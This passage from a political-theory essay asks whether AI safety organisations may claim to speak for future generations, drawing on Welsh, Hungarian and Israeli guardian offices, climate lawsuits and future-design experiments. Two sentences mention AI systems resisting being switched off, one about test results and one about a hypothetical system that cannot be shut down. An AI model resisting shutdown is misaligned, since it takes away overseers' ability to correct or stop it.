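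Disagreement between trustees does little harm if they can only challenge a decision and demand reasons for it. The minister hears two arguments, has both checked and remains responsible for her decision. But if one trustee had a final veto, whoever appointed that trustee would in effect be choosing the policy. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a trustee with a narrow brief, limited powers and living supervisors, but not for just anyone who speaks up.

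### What a volunteer can claim

With its fourth premise narrowed in this way, the argument still supports creating an office, with duties, limits and a procedure for filling it, but it doesn't show who should hold that office. The two-year-old's house needs a trustee, but the neighbour who starts collecting the rent doesn't become her trustee, even if he is honest and good with money. Similarly, future people's need for a trustee doesn't make an AI safety organisation their trustee. Salkin holds that nobody can appoint themselves even as an informal representative.

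Trust law has a category for people like the neighbour. According to a judge quoted by the law firm Carey Olsen, someone who acts as a trustee without a valid appointment is liable for breach of trust much as a proper trustee would be, and has to account to the beneficiaries, but doesn't get the powers that the trust gives its trustees. Roughly speaking, Montanaro also thinks self-appointed representatives take on duties without gaining authority. American courts sometimes let a "next friend" sue for a person who can't appear in court. According to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, the friend needs a significant relationship with that person and has to be truly dedicated to their interests. Many advocates could show dedication, but it is hard to see what relationship they have with people in 2150 that everyone else lacks.

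Thompson's theory doesn't single out advocates either. He asks living citizens and their representatives to act as trustees of the democratic process. An AI safety campaigner is a trustee in that sense, but so are a minister and the head of an AI company. Thompson does see a use for international campaign groups. Nobody knows which countries future people will live in, and governments put their own citizens first, so he thinks official trustees may find such groups more helpful allies than governments. That would still make the groups allies of the official trustees rather than official trustees themselves.

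Advocates can reply that hardly any such offices exist and that the danger is too urgent to wait for governments to create them. If a pipe bursts in the child's house before a court has appointed anyone, the neighbour should turn off the water. But the emergency doesn't entitle him to sell the house, and he should hand over the keys when the trustee arrives.

By the same reasoning, an AI safety organisation may remind a government of people it has forgotten. It should say that nobody appointed it, keep to dangers that are urgent and hard to reverse, and press for an official trustee whom it would not control. CFG did part of this when it asked the UN for a rapporteur on future generations. An organisation that claimed to speak for future generations but opposed an official trustee for them would be like a neighbour who asked the court not to appoint one. An organisation also has less excuse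 for speaking unappointed in a country that already has such an office, as Wales does.

### What the mandate would cover

Thompson doesn't discuss AI, but his mandate suggests a test for an AI safety organisation that wants to act as a trustee while there is no official one. If later citizens could undo a result by ordinary political means, the organisation should leave the matter to them. The table applies this test to several proposals.

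| Aim or proposal | Within the mandate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing human extinction | Yes | Nobody would be left to decide anything |
| Preventing a permanent loss of self-government | Yes | Later citizens could not win it back |
| A ban on superintelligence that later citizens can lift | Yes, if the danger is serious | It keeps their options open |
| A ban that no later majority can lift | Doubtful | It ties the hands of the people it is meant to protect |
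| Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | Voters need reliable information, but later parliaments can write their own rules |
| Compensation for workers who lose income to AI | No | Later parliaments can raise, lower or abolish it |

Advocates can oppose extinction more easily as trustees of the democratic process than as representatives of future individuals, because trustees can object to the end of that process without claiming that extinction wrongs people who will never be born. Extinction would also take the power to decide from everyone alive at the time, which is a reply to the possible objection that a democracy without citizens is no loss to anyone.

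The superintelligence statement passes the test fairly well because its ban is conditional. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is more mixed. Its principle against closing off humanity's future options nearly summarises Thompson's idea. But an organisation acting as a trustee would have to defend the Declaration's criminal penalties for executives as a way to prevent an irreversible disaster, and could not claim that future generations want those penalties.

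Suppose the same organisation also wanted a 30% tax on the profits of AI companies, a monthly payment to every household and a four-day working week. These might be excellent policies, and the organisation would be free to campaign for them, but not as a trustee for people in 2150, because those people will be able to set their own tax rates if they still govern themselves.

The organisation might object that extreme inequality destroys democracy, so its economic programme does protect future voters. This could sometimes be true. If one company controlled nearly all the world's computing power and no government dared to regulate it, later voters might be unable to tax it at all. A trustee could properly oppose that concentration of power. But the organisation would first have to show that the concentration was likely and hard to reverse, and even then it would have a case for limiting the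 company's power, not for a 30% tax rate or a four-day week.

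## Offices, courts and experiments that give future people a voice

Governments have been creating offices for future people since the early 1990s. Judges have had to decide who may represent them in court, and experimenters have included stand-ins for them in negotiations. Most of this experience concerns roads, forests and the climate, but it shows what can happen when someone is given the job of speaking for future people.

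### Twenty-five offices

In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) looked for public bodies that represent future people in the countries that Freedom House, an American research group, rates as free. To count, a body needed people in post, regular access to government or parliament, and a brief that covered many policy areas and gave future people's interests at least as much weight as anyone else's. He found 25 such bodies in 17 countries, mostly in Europe, and sixteen of the bodies still existed.

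Nine of the 25 were independent guardians, usually led by a commissioner whom a government or parliament chose for their expertise. Six were committees inside parliament or the civil service, such as the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. The other ten were councils that brought together employers, unions, environmental groups and others.

Nearly all of these institutions could publish recommendations and give advice. Only four could force politicians to respond, for example by delaying a bill, going to court or requiring the government to explain in writing why it had rejected a recommendation. Belgium's sustainable development council can require such an explanation, but a similar council in Luxembourg cannot.

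Rose scored each body's formal powers out of 21, based on its political tools, the stages of policymaking and branches of government it could reach, and the strength of its legal basis. The two highest scorers, in Hungary and Israel, no longer exist, and neither do the four lowest. Rose suggests that politicians may see a strong guardian as a rival and a weak one as unnecessary. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations was one of the weak ones. Its chairman, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 in protest at French nuclear tests, and the council never recovered.

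Six cases are too few to show whether an office's power affects how long it lasts. Eight of ten councils have survived, compared with four of nine guardians, perhaps because unions and employers have a stake in keeping councils. The score also measures only powers on paper, so finding out whether an office changed any decision requires looking at individual cases.

| Office | Who chose the holder | Strongest formal power | What became of it |
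|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, commissioner, since 2016 | The Welsh Government | Reviewing public bodies, which must answer its recommendations | Still at work |
| Hungary, ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Parliament | Taking cases to court | A deputy with fewer powers replaced it |
| Israel, commissioner, 2001–2005 | The speaker of parliament, with a committee's agreement | Delaying bills | Parliament left the post empty |

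### Wales and the motorway

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, to work towards seven well-being goals. These bodies must meet present needs without compromising later generations' ability to meet their own. The Future Generations Commissioner advises and monitors them and reviews how they apply the Act. A body that rejects a recommendation from a review has to publish its reasons, but the commissioner can't overrule it.

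Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, soon opposed the government that had appointed her. The government wanted to relieve the congested M4 by building a 14-mile motorway south of Newport, through wetlands called the Gwent Levels. Howe argued in her evidence to the public inquiry, *Summary Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2017), that the road was not in future generations' interests and that there were better ways to spend £1 billion. The government told the inquiry that her suggestion of a conflict with the Act was "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*).

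In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although the inquiry's inspector had backed it. Howe called the decision brave. According to the BBC (2019), Drakeford said the cabinet had already decided in April that the £1.4 billion scheme was unaffordable, and damage to wildlife on the Levels was also a factor. Gwent Wildlife Trust and other objectors had also fought the scheme at the inquiry. Howe may have made it easier to reject, but nobody can say the government would have built it without her. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) found that she and the government still disagreed about what the Act meant, even after she got the result she wanted.

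The result may not last. In October 2026 a new Welsh government began an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport. It has ruled out the old route, but Labour now wants an amended version, according to *A U-turn too far*, a blog by a Liberal Democrat councillor (Black, 2026). Howe's successor, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", according to *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026). A commissioner can win an argument and, seven years later, have to make it again to different ministers. That is appropriate for a road, because later voters should be able to change their minds.

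### What the Welsh commissioner does all year

Big disputes of this kind are a small part of the job. In *Cymru Can*, a briefing for the new government, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) reports that public bodies have adopted 22% of the 50 recommendations he made in 2025 and accepted another 30%. His office also gave advice on 492 occasions in 2025–26. These figures are his own, and they measure agreement rather than improvements in people's lives. The Welsh Government has also named his office's reviews as a leading factor behind a 2023 duty on public bodies to buy goods and services responsibly.

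A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, was more critical. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) summarises the committee's findings that progress has been too slow, public bodies still put short-term budgets first, and the Act lacks the power to hold them to account. The committee wants reform before the 2030 election, and the governing party, Plaid Cymru, has promised a review.

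Some of the commissioner's successes have only a loose connection with future people. He is proud that 27 public bodies have backed his call to pay the Real Living Wage and that more councils are putting Welsh vegetables in school meals. Both may be good policies, but neither would be his business if he were a trustee in Thompson's narrow sense, who protects later citizens' power to decide. Later parliaments can set wages and plan school lunches for themselves. Parliament gave the Welsh office a much broader brief, so the commissioner has a mandate for these campaigns that an AI safety organisation would not have.

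The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, a ten-year-old living in 2050 whom the commissioner, Walker, invented. She thanks the people of the 2020s for clean air and difficult decisions, and quotes the name of the commissioner's strategy, Cymru Can. She may work well as a way to get civil servants to picture the future, but her thanks are weak evidence of what future people will think. A real ten-year-old in 2050 might complain that Wales had spent too little on hospitals or built too few roads, and the commissioner can't learn of such complaints from an invented character.

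### A commissioner asks for an AI pause

On 21 November 2026, Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place, according to *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026). He also wants decisions about the data centres to follow the Act.

This is close to what AI safety advocates ask for, since it would stop something until certain conditions are met, but it concerns where companies may put buildings. A company that could not build in Wales could train the same model in Texas. Walker's earlier interest in AI was also mostly about things other than safety. The Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) records that his strategy for 2023–2030 made AI and digital technology an area of focus because of what they could do for healthcare, transport and education,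 and because almost one in five people in Wales lacked basic digital skills.

A devolved government has little control over the training of the most powerful models, so its commissioner has good reason to concentrate on land and public services. His focus is therefore weak evidence for an advocate who concludes that official guardians overlook extinction and that volunteers need to fill the gap. The episode is better evidence of what a legal mandate adds. Walker doesn't have to explain why anyone should treat him as a guardian of future generations, because an elected parliament created the job. Ministers can refuse the pause, and people who want the data centres know whom to complain about and where.

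### Two strong offices that disappeared

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints and was the only official in Rose's study with access to the courts. His office had a constitutional basis, the strongest legal protection there is, but it lasted less than four years. A new governing party won enough seats to write a new constitution, which merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office from January 2012. Future generations now have a deputy commissioner, who has to go through his superior to reach the government.

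The deputy has still had some influence. Gyula Bándi, the deputy at the time, opposed a law that would have let people drill shallow wells without a permit, and Hungary's constitutional court struck it down in 2018, partly because the state has to protect groundwater for later generations. But the country's president had referred the law to the court, and the judges relied on a constitutional duty that would have existed without Bándi.

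Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill that might harm future generations and ask the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for time to prepare an opinion. In a busy legislature, such a request can act as a temporary veto, because a delayed bill may lose its place on the agenda or its majority. Shoham was the only person in Rose's study who had a formal role when politicians adopted a law.

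Candidates for the office needed a relevant degree and five years' experience, and could not have been politically active in the previous two years. A public committee had to nominate at least two people, each with the support of at least four of its members, and the speaker of parliament chose one of them. This is close to the selection model Zwarthoed describes, in which careful appointment makes up for the lack of a threat of dismissal.

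Shoham said he aimed to keep the widest range of choices open to future people rather than work out what they would want, which is close to Thompson's view. By his own account, he reviewed or initiated dozens of bills, including measures on preventive healthcare and Israel's coastal environment. The Knesset's description of the office also listed "the consequences of a technological development" among the harms he might raise. A successor could have used those words to examine a bill about AI, but parliament didn't fill the post when Shoham's term ended. The law that created it nevertheless stayed in force for years.

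Neither office could call on future people for help, and neither failed because those people were unhappy with it. If a government abolishes a union's rights, the union can strike and its members can vote against the government. Future people can do neither, so their ombudsman depends on living politicians, whom the office is meant to challenge. A new office needs living supporters, and its designers have to keep those supporters from taking it over.

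### The envoy the UN has not appointed

World leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at a UN summit in New York in September 2024. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes it as the first agreement between governments to enshrine the interests of people not yet born. Governments promised to take those interests into account. They also "took note" of the secretary-general's proposal for a special envoy for future generations, but that wording does not commit them to pay for one.

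In June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the envoy's post, though by July officials had drafted its terms of reference and a budget. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms, and Tilbury found no change in August 2026. Officials have planned a network of contacts for future generations across UN agencies. Governments will review the declaration at a high-level meeting in 2028.

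The Centre for Future Generations asked the UN for a rapporteur on future generations within its AI dialogue, but the UN has not yet appointed its envoy for future generations. A smaller request would be to include AI in the envoy's duties, if the UN appoints one.

The European Commission, where Glenn Micallef's portfolio includes intergenerational fairness, has moved faster. In March 2026 it adopted a strategy that makes checking how major proposals affect young people part of its normal lawmaking procedure. Tilbury, who once held a post in Gibraltar like the Welsh commissioner's, argues that fairness between generations will influence decisions only if it becomes part of such everyday procedures. These checks also avoid much of the problem of representation, because an official assessing a proposal's effects on people now aged 15 is checking a fact about living people and can ask some of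 them.

### Children and forests

Courts are stricter than consultations about who may speak for others, because their judgments are binding. A person who brings a case must usually have standing, which means showing that the harm affects them personally.

The main exception is the Philippine case *Oposa v. Factoran*. In 1990 a group of children, with their parents and the lawyer Antonio Oposa, asked a court to cancel the country's logging licences before the last virgin forests disappeared. The trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1993 the Supreme Court reinstated it and ruled that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. It based the ruling on each generation's responsibility to the next and on the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

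The ruling did less than its worldwide fame suggests. The children were alive and the forests were disappearing in their lifetimes, so they could have sued on their own behalf. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial without cancelling any licences, and the children's side did not pursue it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the ruling a pyrrhic victory.

Justice Marvic Leonen, a later member of the same court, wanted to abandon the doctrine. In *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), a case about an American warship that ran aground on a protected reef, he warned that people who sue for the unborn may bind them to arguments they never chose, and that a failed case may close the question for them. He would have allowed such suits, if at all, only where there was a clear legal basis, an existing right, an imminent catastrophe, and no possibility of conflicting interests among the people represented.

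AI safety advocates could argue that the threat is imminent, but they would have much more trouble with conflicting interests. A person born in 2050 with an inherited disease might have wanted AI to develop faster, while her healthy neighbour might have wanted a longer pause. Leonen's condition would rule out a suit on behalf of both of them, and it is hard to think of an AI policy on which future people's interests wouldn't conflict in this way.

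### Young people suing for themselves

In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of young people who, among others, had challenged a climate law that set targets for cutting emissions up to 2030 but contained little about what would follow. The court did not let anyone represent the unborn. The judges stated that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce, and that the young people were relying on their own rights.

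The judges relied on an estimate by government advisers that from 2020 Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still do its share to limit warming. Under the law, the country would have used up nearly all of that by 2030. People who were young in 2021 would then have faced sudden, severe cuts that restricted almost everything they did. The judges held that a government can violate people's freedom now by making harsh restrictions unavoidable later. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan for the years after 2030, and it adopted stricter targets within months.

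A German student who fears a loss of control over AI could try the same argument. She would say that today's lax rules will take away her own freedom in 2040, and would not need to mention anyone unborn. But there is no agreed figure for how much AI development a country can allow before its citizens lose control, so she could not show the judges how much of that limit the government was using up.

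In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans sued their government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. The climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of the young people had suffered harm and that the government's policies had contributed to it. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one, because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise the national energy plan the plaintiffs wanted. Since the court could not help the living plaintiffs, it did not need to decide whether Hansen could speak for future generations. Further attempts failed, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

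That obstacle would be at least as high for AI. A group that asked an American court to make the government keep superintelligence under control would be asking for something nobody yet knows how to do. A narrower request, such as enforcing a law that requires a company to publish a safety plan, would have a better chance.

### The Strasbourg test

The most useful ruling for an organisation is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. The court ruled the individual complaints of four elderly women inadmissible because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. It accepted the complaint of their association, which had more than 2,000 members, all older Swiss women.

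The judges set conditions for associations because they did not want to let just anyone sue in the public interest. An association must be lawfully established in the country or have the right to act there. Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in that country. It must also be "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for people there whose lives, health or well-being are under threat. The court judges this by factors such as the association's purpose, non-profit status, activities in the country, membership and transparency of governance.

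Suppose an AI safety organisation in Brussels has ten staff, three large donors and no members, and wants to sue Belgium for failing to regulate dangerous AI. It is a registered non-profit, so it meets the condition of being lawfully established.

The organisation's statutes cause it more trouble. They commit it to "safeguarding humanity's long-term future", but the court is concerned with the rights of people in Belgium. The organisation could quickly amend them, but it might be reluctant to, because the new wording would narrow its cause to protecting some 12 million people, most of whom have never thought of it as their defender.

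The organisation would find it even harder to show that it is representative. An association can act for affected people who have not joined it, so a lack of members would not necessarily disqualify it. But the judges would look for a connection between the organisation and the Belgian public, and three donors and a good research record are a weak one. A rival association of 2,000 Belgians who fear for their own lives, elect a board and publish its accounts would be in a far better position, even if its members had no expertise in AI.

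Both groups might still lose, because the court made these rules for climate change, where governments had already accepted the scientific evidence and signed treaties about it. There is no comparable agreement about extinction from AI, as the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates shows. One of the 17 judges, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone too far even on climate change.

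Neither group would be suing on behalf of the unborn, either. The judges said that later generations are likely to bear a growing burden, and that associations can speak up for people disadvantaged in today's politics. But they held that a state's legal obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights are to living people. So although future people were a reason to take the case seriously, the judges decided it on the older women's rights.

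AI safety groups have found an easier way into court by asking to file briefs in other people's lawsuits. An outsider who files such a brief gives the judge information or an argument and asks for no remedy of their own. When Elon Musk sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, asked in December 2024 to file a brief supporting him. It argued that the public has an interest in keeping such powerful technology under a charity that is bound to put safety first. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to do the same in April 2025. They did not need to represent humanity, because their brief was worth reading for what they had seen while working at the company.

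### Negotiating with an imaginary generation

Experiments, unlike offices and lawsuits, can show what would have happened without a spokesperson for the future. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others in Japan have developed an approach called future design, in which some participants take on the role of people from a later generation.

In the best-known study, *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) had groups of three play a game in sequence, with each group representing a generation. The first group chose either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to divide among its members. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller sum, the options stayed the same.

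Each group earns more by taking the larger sum, but the groups earn less in total if they all do so. If four groups in a row take the larger sum, they get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen, a total of 9,000. If all four take the smaller sum, each gets 2,700, a total of 10,800. Only the first group does better when they all take the larger sum. The second gets the same either way, and the fourth gets two thirds less.

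When no member had a special role, 28% of groups chose the smaller sum. In other groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of future generations. This person earned money from the group's choice like everyone else and had no veto. Of these groups, 60% chose the smaller sum.

That is a large effect for such a small change, and it supports Thompson's hope that a role can shape the person who holds it. It also counters the suspicion that a spokesperson without power makes no difference, since one member in a group of three, with no authority beyond the assigned role, was enough to change many groups' decisions.

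Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, found a similar effect without using a spokesperson. They asked people to imagine being in the next generation, say what they would want from the present one, and then make their own choice. This made people less likely to take the greedy option when earlier players had already done a lot of damage. In Bangladesh, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) found that city dwellers chose the sustainable option much less often than villagers, so a percentage from one Japanese laboratory may not hold elsewhere.

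Future design has also been tried outside the laboratory. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019) watched residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba draw up a vision for 2060. Some groups discussed it as themselves and others as people living in 2060, and then the two sides negotiated. The 2060 groups were more willing to take on complicated, slow projects, and more than half of the measures in the agreed plan came from them. This is encouraging, but a plan is easy to agree to, and it would take decades to find out whether the town's real residents in 2060 are pleased with it.

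The main limit in applying Kamijo's game to AI is that its players knew later groups wanted more money and knew exactly how to give it to them. They only had to decide whether to give up some of their own. With AI, people disagree about whether a pause would help later generations at all. Role-playing people from 2150 could make Ann and Ben care more about that year without bringing their estimates of the risk closer together.

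The researchers also appointed the spokesperson in the experiment, picking one person and explaining the job. They didn't test what happens when a player who already wanted the smaller sum claims, unasked, to speak for the future. The other two players might reasonably listen to her less.

Another experiment suggests that some future people need a fair vote among the living more than they need a spokesperson. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) let groups of five draw on a common pool that would refill for the next group only if they left enough in it. A greedy minority nearly always ruined the pool when each person decided alone, but it survived when the group voted and everyone had to take the median amount. Voting failed when it didn't bind everyone. Most people were considerate of the next group even though nobody spoke for it. If AI is like this pool,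 the main danger is that a few companies can act without everyone else's agreement, and a binding rule would help future people more than a representative would.

### What a volunteer would have to add

The Israeli commissioner had to satisfy a public committee before he could speak for anyone. The Welsh commissioner has a fixed term, duties listed in statute, auditors, and a parliamentary committee that can criticise him in public. The Swiss association had members and a purpose written into its statutes, and it defended residents of Switzerland. Even the player in Kamijo's game had instructions from someone else.

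An AI safety organisation could get some of this on its own. It could admit ordinary members and let them elect the board. It could limit its leaders' terms, publish its donors and accounts, and state which dangers it will speak about. It could pay an outside reviewer to check its claims each year, and promise to publish the results. These steps would make it more accountable to living people and give a court or a minister better reasons to hear it.

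An AI safety organisation still could not appoint itself or oblige a government to answer. A public body would have to give it a place, and the least troubling model may be the Belgian council, where environmental groups sit beside unions, employers and youth organisations. The government has to give reasons when it rejects their joint recommendations. On such a council, an AI safety organisation would be one member among many, and the others could tell it when it was wrong about the future.

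## Whether advocates need to claim representation at all

Members and elected boards matter most to an organisation that wants to speak for other people. An AI safety organisation could give up speaking for others and still take part in consultations. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the law professor John Bliss found that some lawyers who work on existential risk already doubt that they represent anyone.

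### Lawyers whose clients cannot instruct them

Bliss spent three years among people who do legal and political work on existential risk. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he observed the Legal Priorities Project, a small research organisation, sitting in on 59 online meetings and reading internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people from the project and similar organisations. This kind of study, called an ethnography, can show how advocates reason among themselves, which is hard to learn from their press releases.

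One participant saw the work as giving a voice to people "who have been underrepresented". Others doubted that they represented future generations at all. They thought representing people implies a fiduciary relationship, in which one person has a duty to act loyally for another, and that nobody can have one with people who can't communicate.

That reason is too strong, because the trustee of a family fortune can owe duties to unborn grandchildren. A better reason for the lawyers to avoid the word "represent" is that nobody has appointed them.

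In one meeting, Bliss suggested names for the project's kind of accountability. One was "astronomical value accountability", because the future might hold about 10 million billion human lives. Participants disliked it, partly because it implied that influencing the far future matters more than anything else, which most of them doubted. One participant preferred "internal accountability", explaining that an organisation with living constituents gets direct feedback from them, but people who work for future generations have to rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing the most good.

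If Maria told her neighbours that she was accountable to her own conscience, they would rightly conclude that she wasn't accountable to them. Internal accountability is a kind of self-discipline, which may make advocates more careful but can't correct a mistake they have all missed.

Other people can still restrain an organisation that has no constituents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways of holding international bodies to account. These include funders withholding money, similar organisations evaluating each other's work, and an organisation's fear for its reputation. Bliss saw plenty of mutual criticism. Participants often asked for counterarguments, and some organisations in the field give prizes for the best criticism of their priorities. He found participants more willing to question their own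 assumptions than the academics he knew. But the critics mostly came from the same community, and one participant worried that its members might become too nice to disagree.

Some participants feared that if they answered only to people so distant and abstract, they would in practice answer to nobody and start reaching conclusions that suited themselves. They guarded against this by thinking about what their money could do now. For example, the $5,000 they spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable illness. Making this comparison helps prevent waste, but it doesn't make them accountable, because they also decide whether the event was worth it.

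Most participants also wanted to be accountable to people alive today. One disagreed, and thought that following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant generations. People may well have that bias, but an advocate who reasons this way can attribute every public objection to it.

Bliss is open about his closeness to the group. He came to take part in its strategic discussions, agrees that existential risk matters, and invited participants to comment on a draft. He reports what "some" or "most" participants thought without giving numbers. The study is therefore good evidence that people in the field have these doubts, but it doesn't show how many AI safety advocates share them.

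### Basic needs and open options

When participants asked themselves what future people would want, they often fell back on basic needs, meaning survival and a minimum of well-being. Another common answer was optionality, the principle of avoiding irreversible changes that would leave later generations less free to choose.

Preventing extinction or a permanent tyranny would both protect people's basic needs and keep their options open, but these two principles can conflict. An AI system might, for example, guarantee everyone food, medicine and safety forever, but only if nobody could switch it off. An advocate who cared only about basic needs would accept such a system, while one who cared only about options would reject it. An advocate who cares about both has to decide which matters more, and can't ask the people who would live under the system.

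It is also hard to count the options a policy leaves open, because every policy closes some. A pause in AI development leaves people in 2040 free to build superintelligence or not, but a man who dies in 2035 loses his chance at a cure that AI might have found. The test in Thompson's democratic trusteeship, which is whether later people could reverse a choice, is more useful.

Neither principle requires anyone to represent future generations. Advocates who show that nobody will be able to switch a system off do not also have to claim that future generations would object.

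### The expert witness

An advocate can offer officials knowledge, one of the three grounds for giving a submission weight. The Legal Priorities Project has moved in this direction. It originally aimed to reduce existential risk and promote "the flourishing of future generations", according to *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. The project is now the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, and works only on AI. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes its current mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law" and mentions neither extinction nor future generations.

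LawAI gives policymakers legal research on topics such as enforcing the EU's AI Act, and officials can check that research against the text of the Act.

The drawback for advocates is that an expert's authority covers only what the expert knows. An engineer who has tested a model can say how often it resisted being switched off, but her expertise doesn't qualify her to say how much risk a country should accept in return for new medicines, because that depends on what people value. If she tells a committee that the risk is "unacceptable", she is giving her opinion as a citizen, and it should count for no more than anyone else's.

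Experts also have to admit what they don't know, and Bliss found that advocates don't always do so in front of officials. Participants distrusted anyone in their own circle who sounded too certain, but they often played down their own doubts when talking to policymakers. One said that people in policy dislike the way effective altruists talk about uncertainty, so "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Some simplification is unavoidable, but officials who hear only the confident version will give it too much weight. They should ask advocates what they would say to a sceptical colleague.

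Leaving future generations out of a submission can also hide why the organisation wrote it. LawAI's earlier aims might help to explain which parts of the AI Act it chose to study, though they are no reason to doubt its reading of the Act. An organisation can tell officials that it was founded out of concern for future generations without claiming to speak for them.

### The carrier of an argument

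An advocate might also ask for a hearing because nobody else will make a particular argument. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) develop this idea in *Discursive Representation*, starting from a remark by the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, although they hadn't asked him to. Dryzek and Niemeyer think his claim makes most sense if he represents a way of talking about Africa, in which Africans are victims of an unjust world with a claim on the conscience of the rich.

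They call a shared way of understanding an issue a discourse. It includes assumptions about who can act, what motives they have and which relationships are natural, and it usually has its own metaphors. People who disagree about AI often differ in these assumptions. Safety advocates often describe AI systems as agents that may pursue goals of their own. Critics who object to calling those systems "rogue" think the companies are the agents that matter. For Andreessen and others who want faster development, the main danger is delay.

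Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that governments make better decisions when critics have examined a policy from every relevant angle, however many people hold each view. If most people in a meeting lean one way at the start, discussion tends to push them further that way. Allocating seats in proportion to each view's popularity can therefore produce a more extreme result than anyone wanted. Even a view that nobody holds may be worth including. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint, and they observe that the number of saints grew rapidly after Pope John Paul II abolished the post.

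They add that one person can belong to several discourses. A government employee might think one party morally better but vote for the other to save her job. Her vote expresses only her fear of losing the job, but a debate that included both discourses would also reflect her moral views. A grandmother with a failing heart may want AI to produce a cure soon and also want her grandchildren to grow up in a world that people still control. A pollster would have to record her as for or against a pause. If officials heard the best case for each side, they would hear both of her concerns.

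This approach suits international bodies because they have no electorate to choose their members. An AI safety organisation could have asked for a place at the UN's Geneva Dialogue on the grounds that nobody else there would argue against building superintelligence. It wouldn't have needed to show that the argument was popular, or that people in 2150 would agree with it.

But the same reasoning limits how many places advocates can ask for. If five safety organisations make the same argument, the host needs to invite only one. Inviting all five could mislead people, since Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an experiment in which a message gained more weight from repetition than from the number of people presenting it. The host should also invite someone to answer the argument. Participants told Bliss that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk because the proposals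 seemed to draw attention away from their people's present problems and came from countries they distrusted. Their discourse deserves a hearing for the same reason.

Somebody still has to decide which discourses are relevant. A minister who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction could exclude discourses about it. The advocate would then need evidence that the danger is plausible, and would again be acting as an expert.

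An advantage of relying on argument is that anyone can make one, whatever their background. Bliss reports that a member of the Legal Priorities Project ran an eleven-week course on longtermism for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of them at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty and corruption. By the end, they rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern. The organiser surveyed the students himself, and the course is likely to have attracted students who were open to the idea. But the result suggests that the argument can persuade people far from Oxford, where much of the field began.

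### The holder of power

Montanaro answered the question "Who elected Oxfam?" by arguing that self-appointed representatives can sometimes be legitimate. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), would rather ask whether groups like Oxfam have misused their power, which can resemble a government's. Most international aid and human rights groups deny that they represent anyone, and in one survey fewer than 10% claimed to speak for people or organisations in poorer countries. Rubenstein thinks that they sometimes do act as representatives. But critics who accuse a group of representing people badly first have to prove that it was representing them, which the group can deny.

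Rubenstein's main example is a provision on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo in a 2010 American law. Companies had to show that minerals in their products had not come from the country or had not contributed to the conflict there. The campaign groups Enough and Global Witness wrote the provision with the activist John Prendergast. American and Congolese critics warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work. Rubenstein judges that the critics were largely right. Congolese civil society groups estimated that the law had harmed between 5 and 12 million miners and their dependants, though Enough disagrees about its effects.

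It is hard to say whether Enough represented the miners, but it did help write a law that could destroy people's livelihoods. According to one academic critic, members of Congress who relied on Enough heard hardly any dissenting voices. A group with that much influence ought to make sure that lawmakers hear from the people who may suffer, whether or not it represents them.

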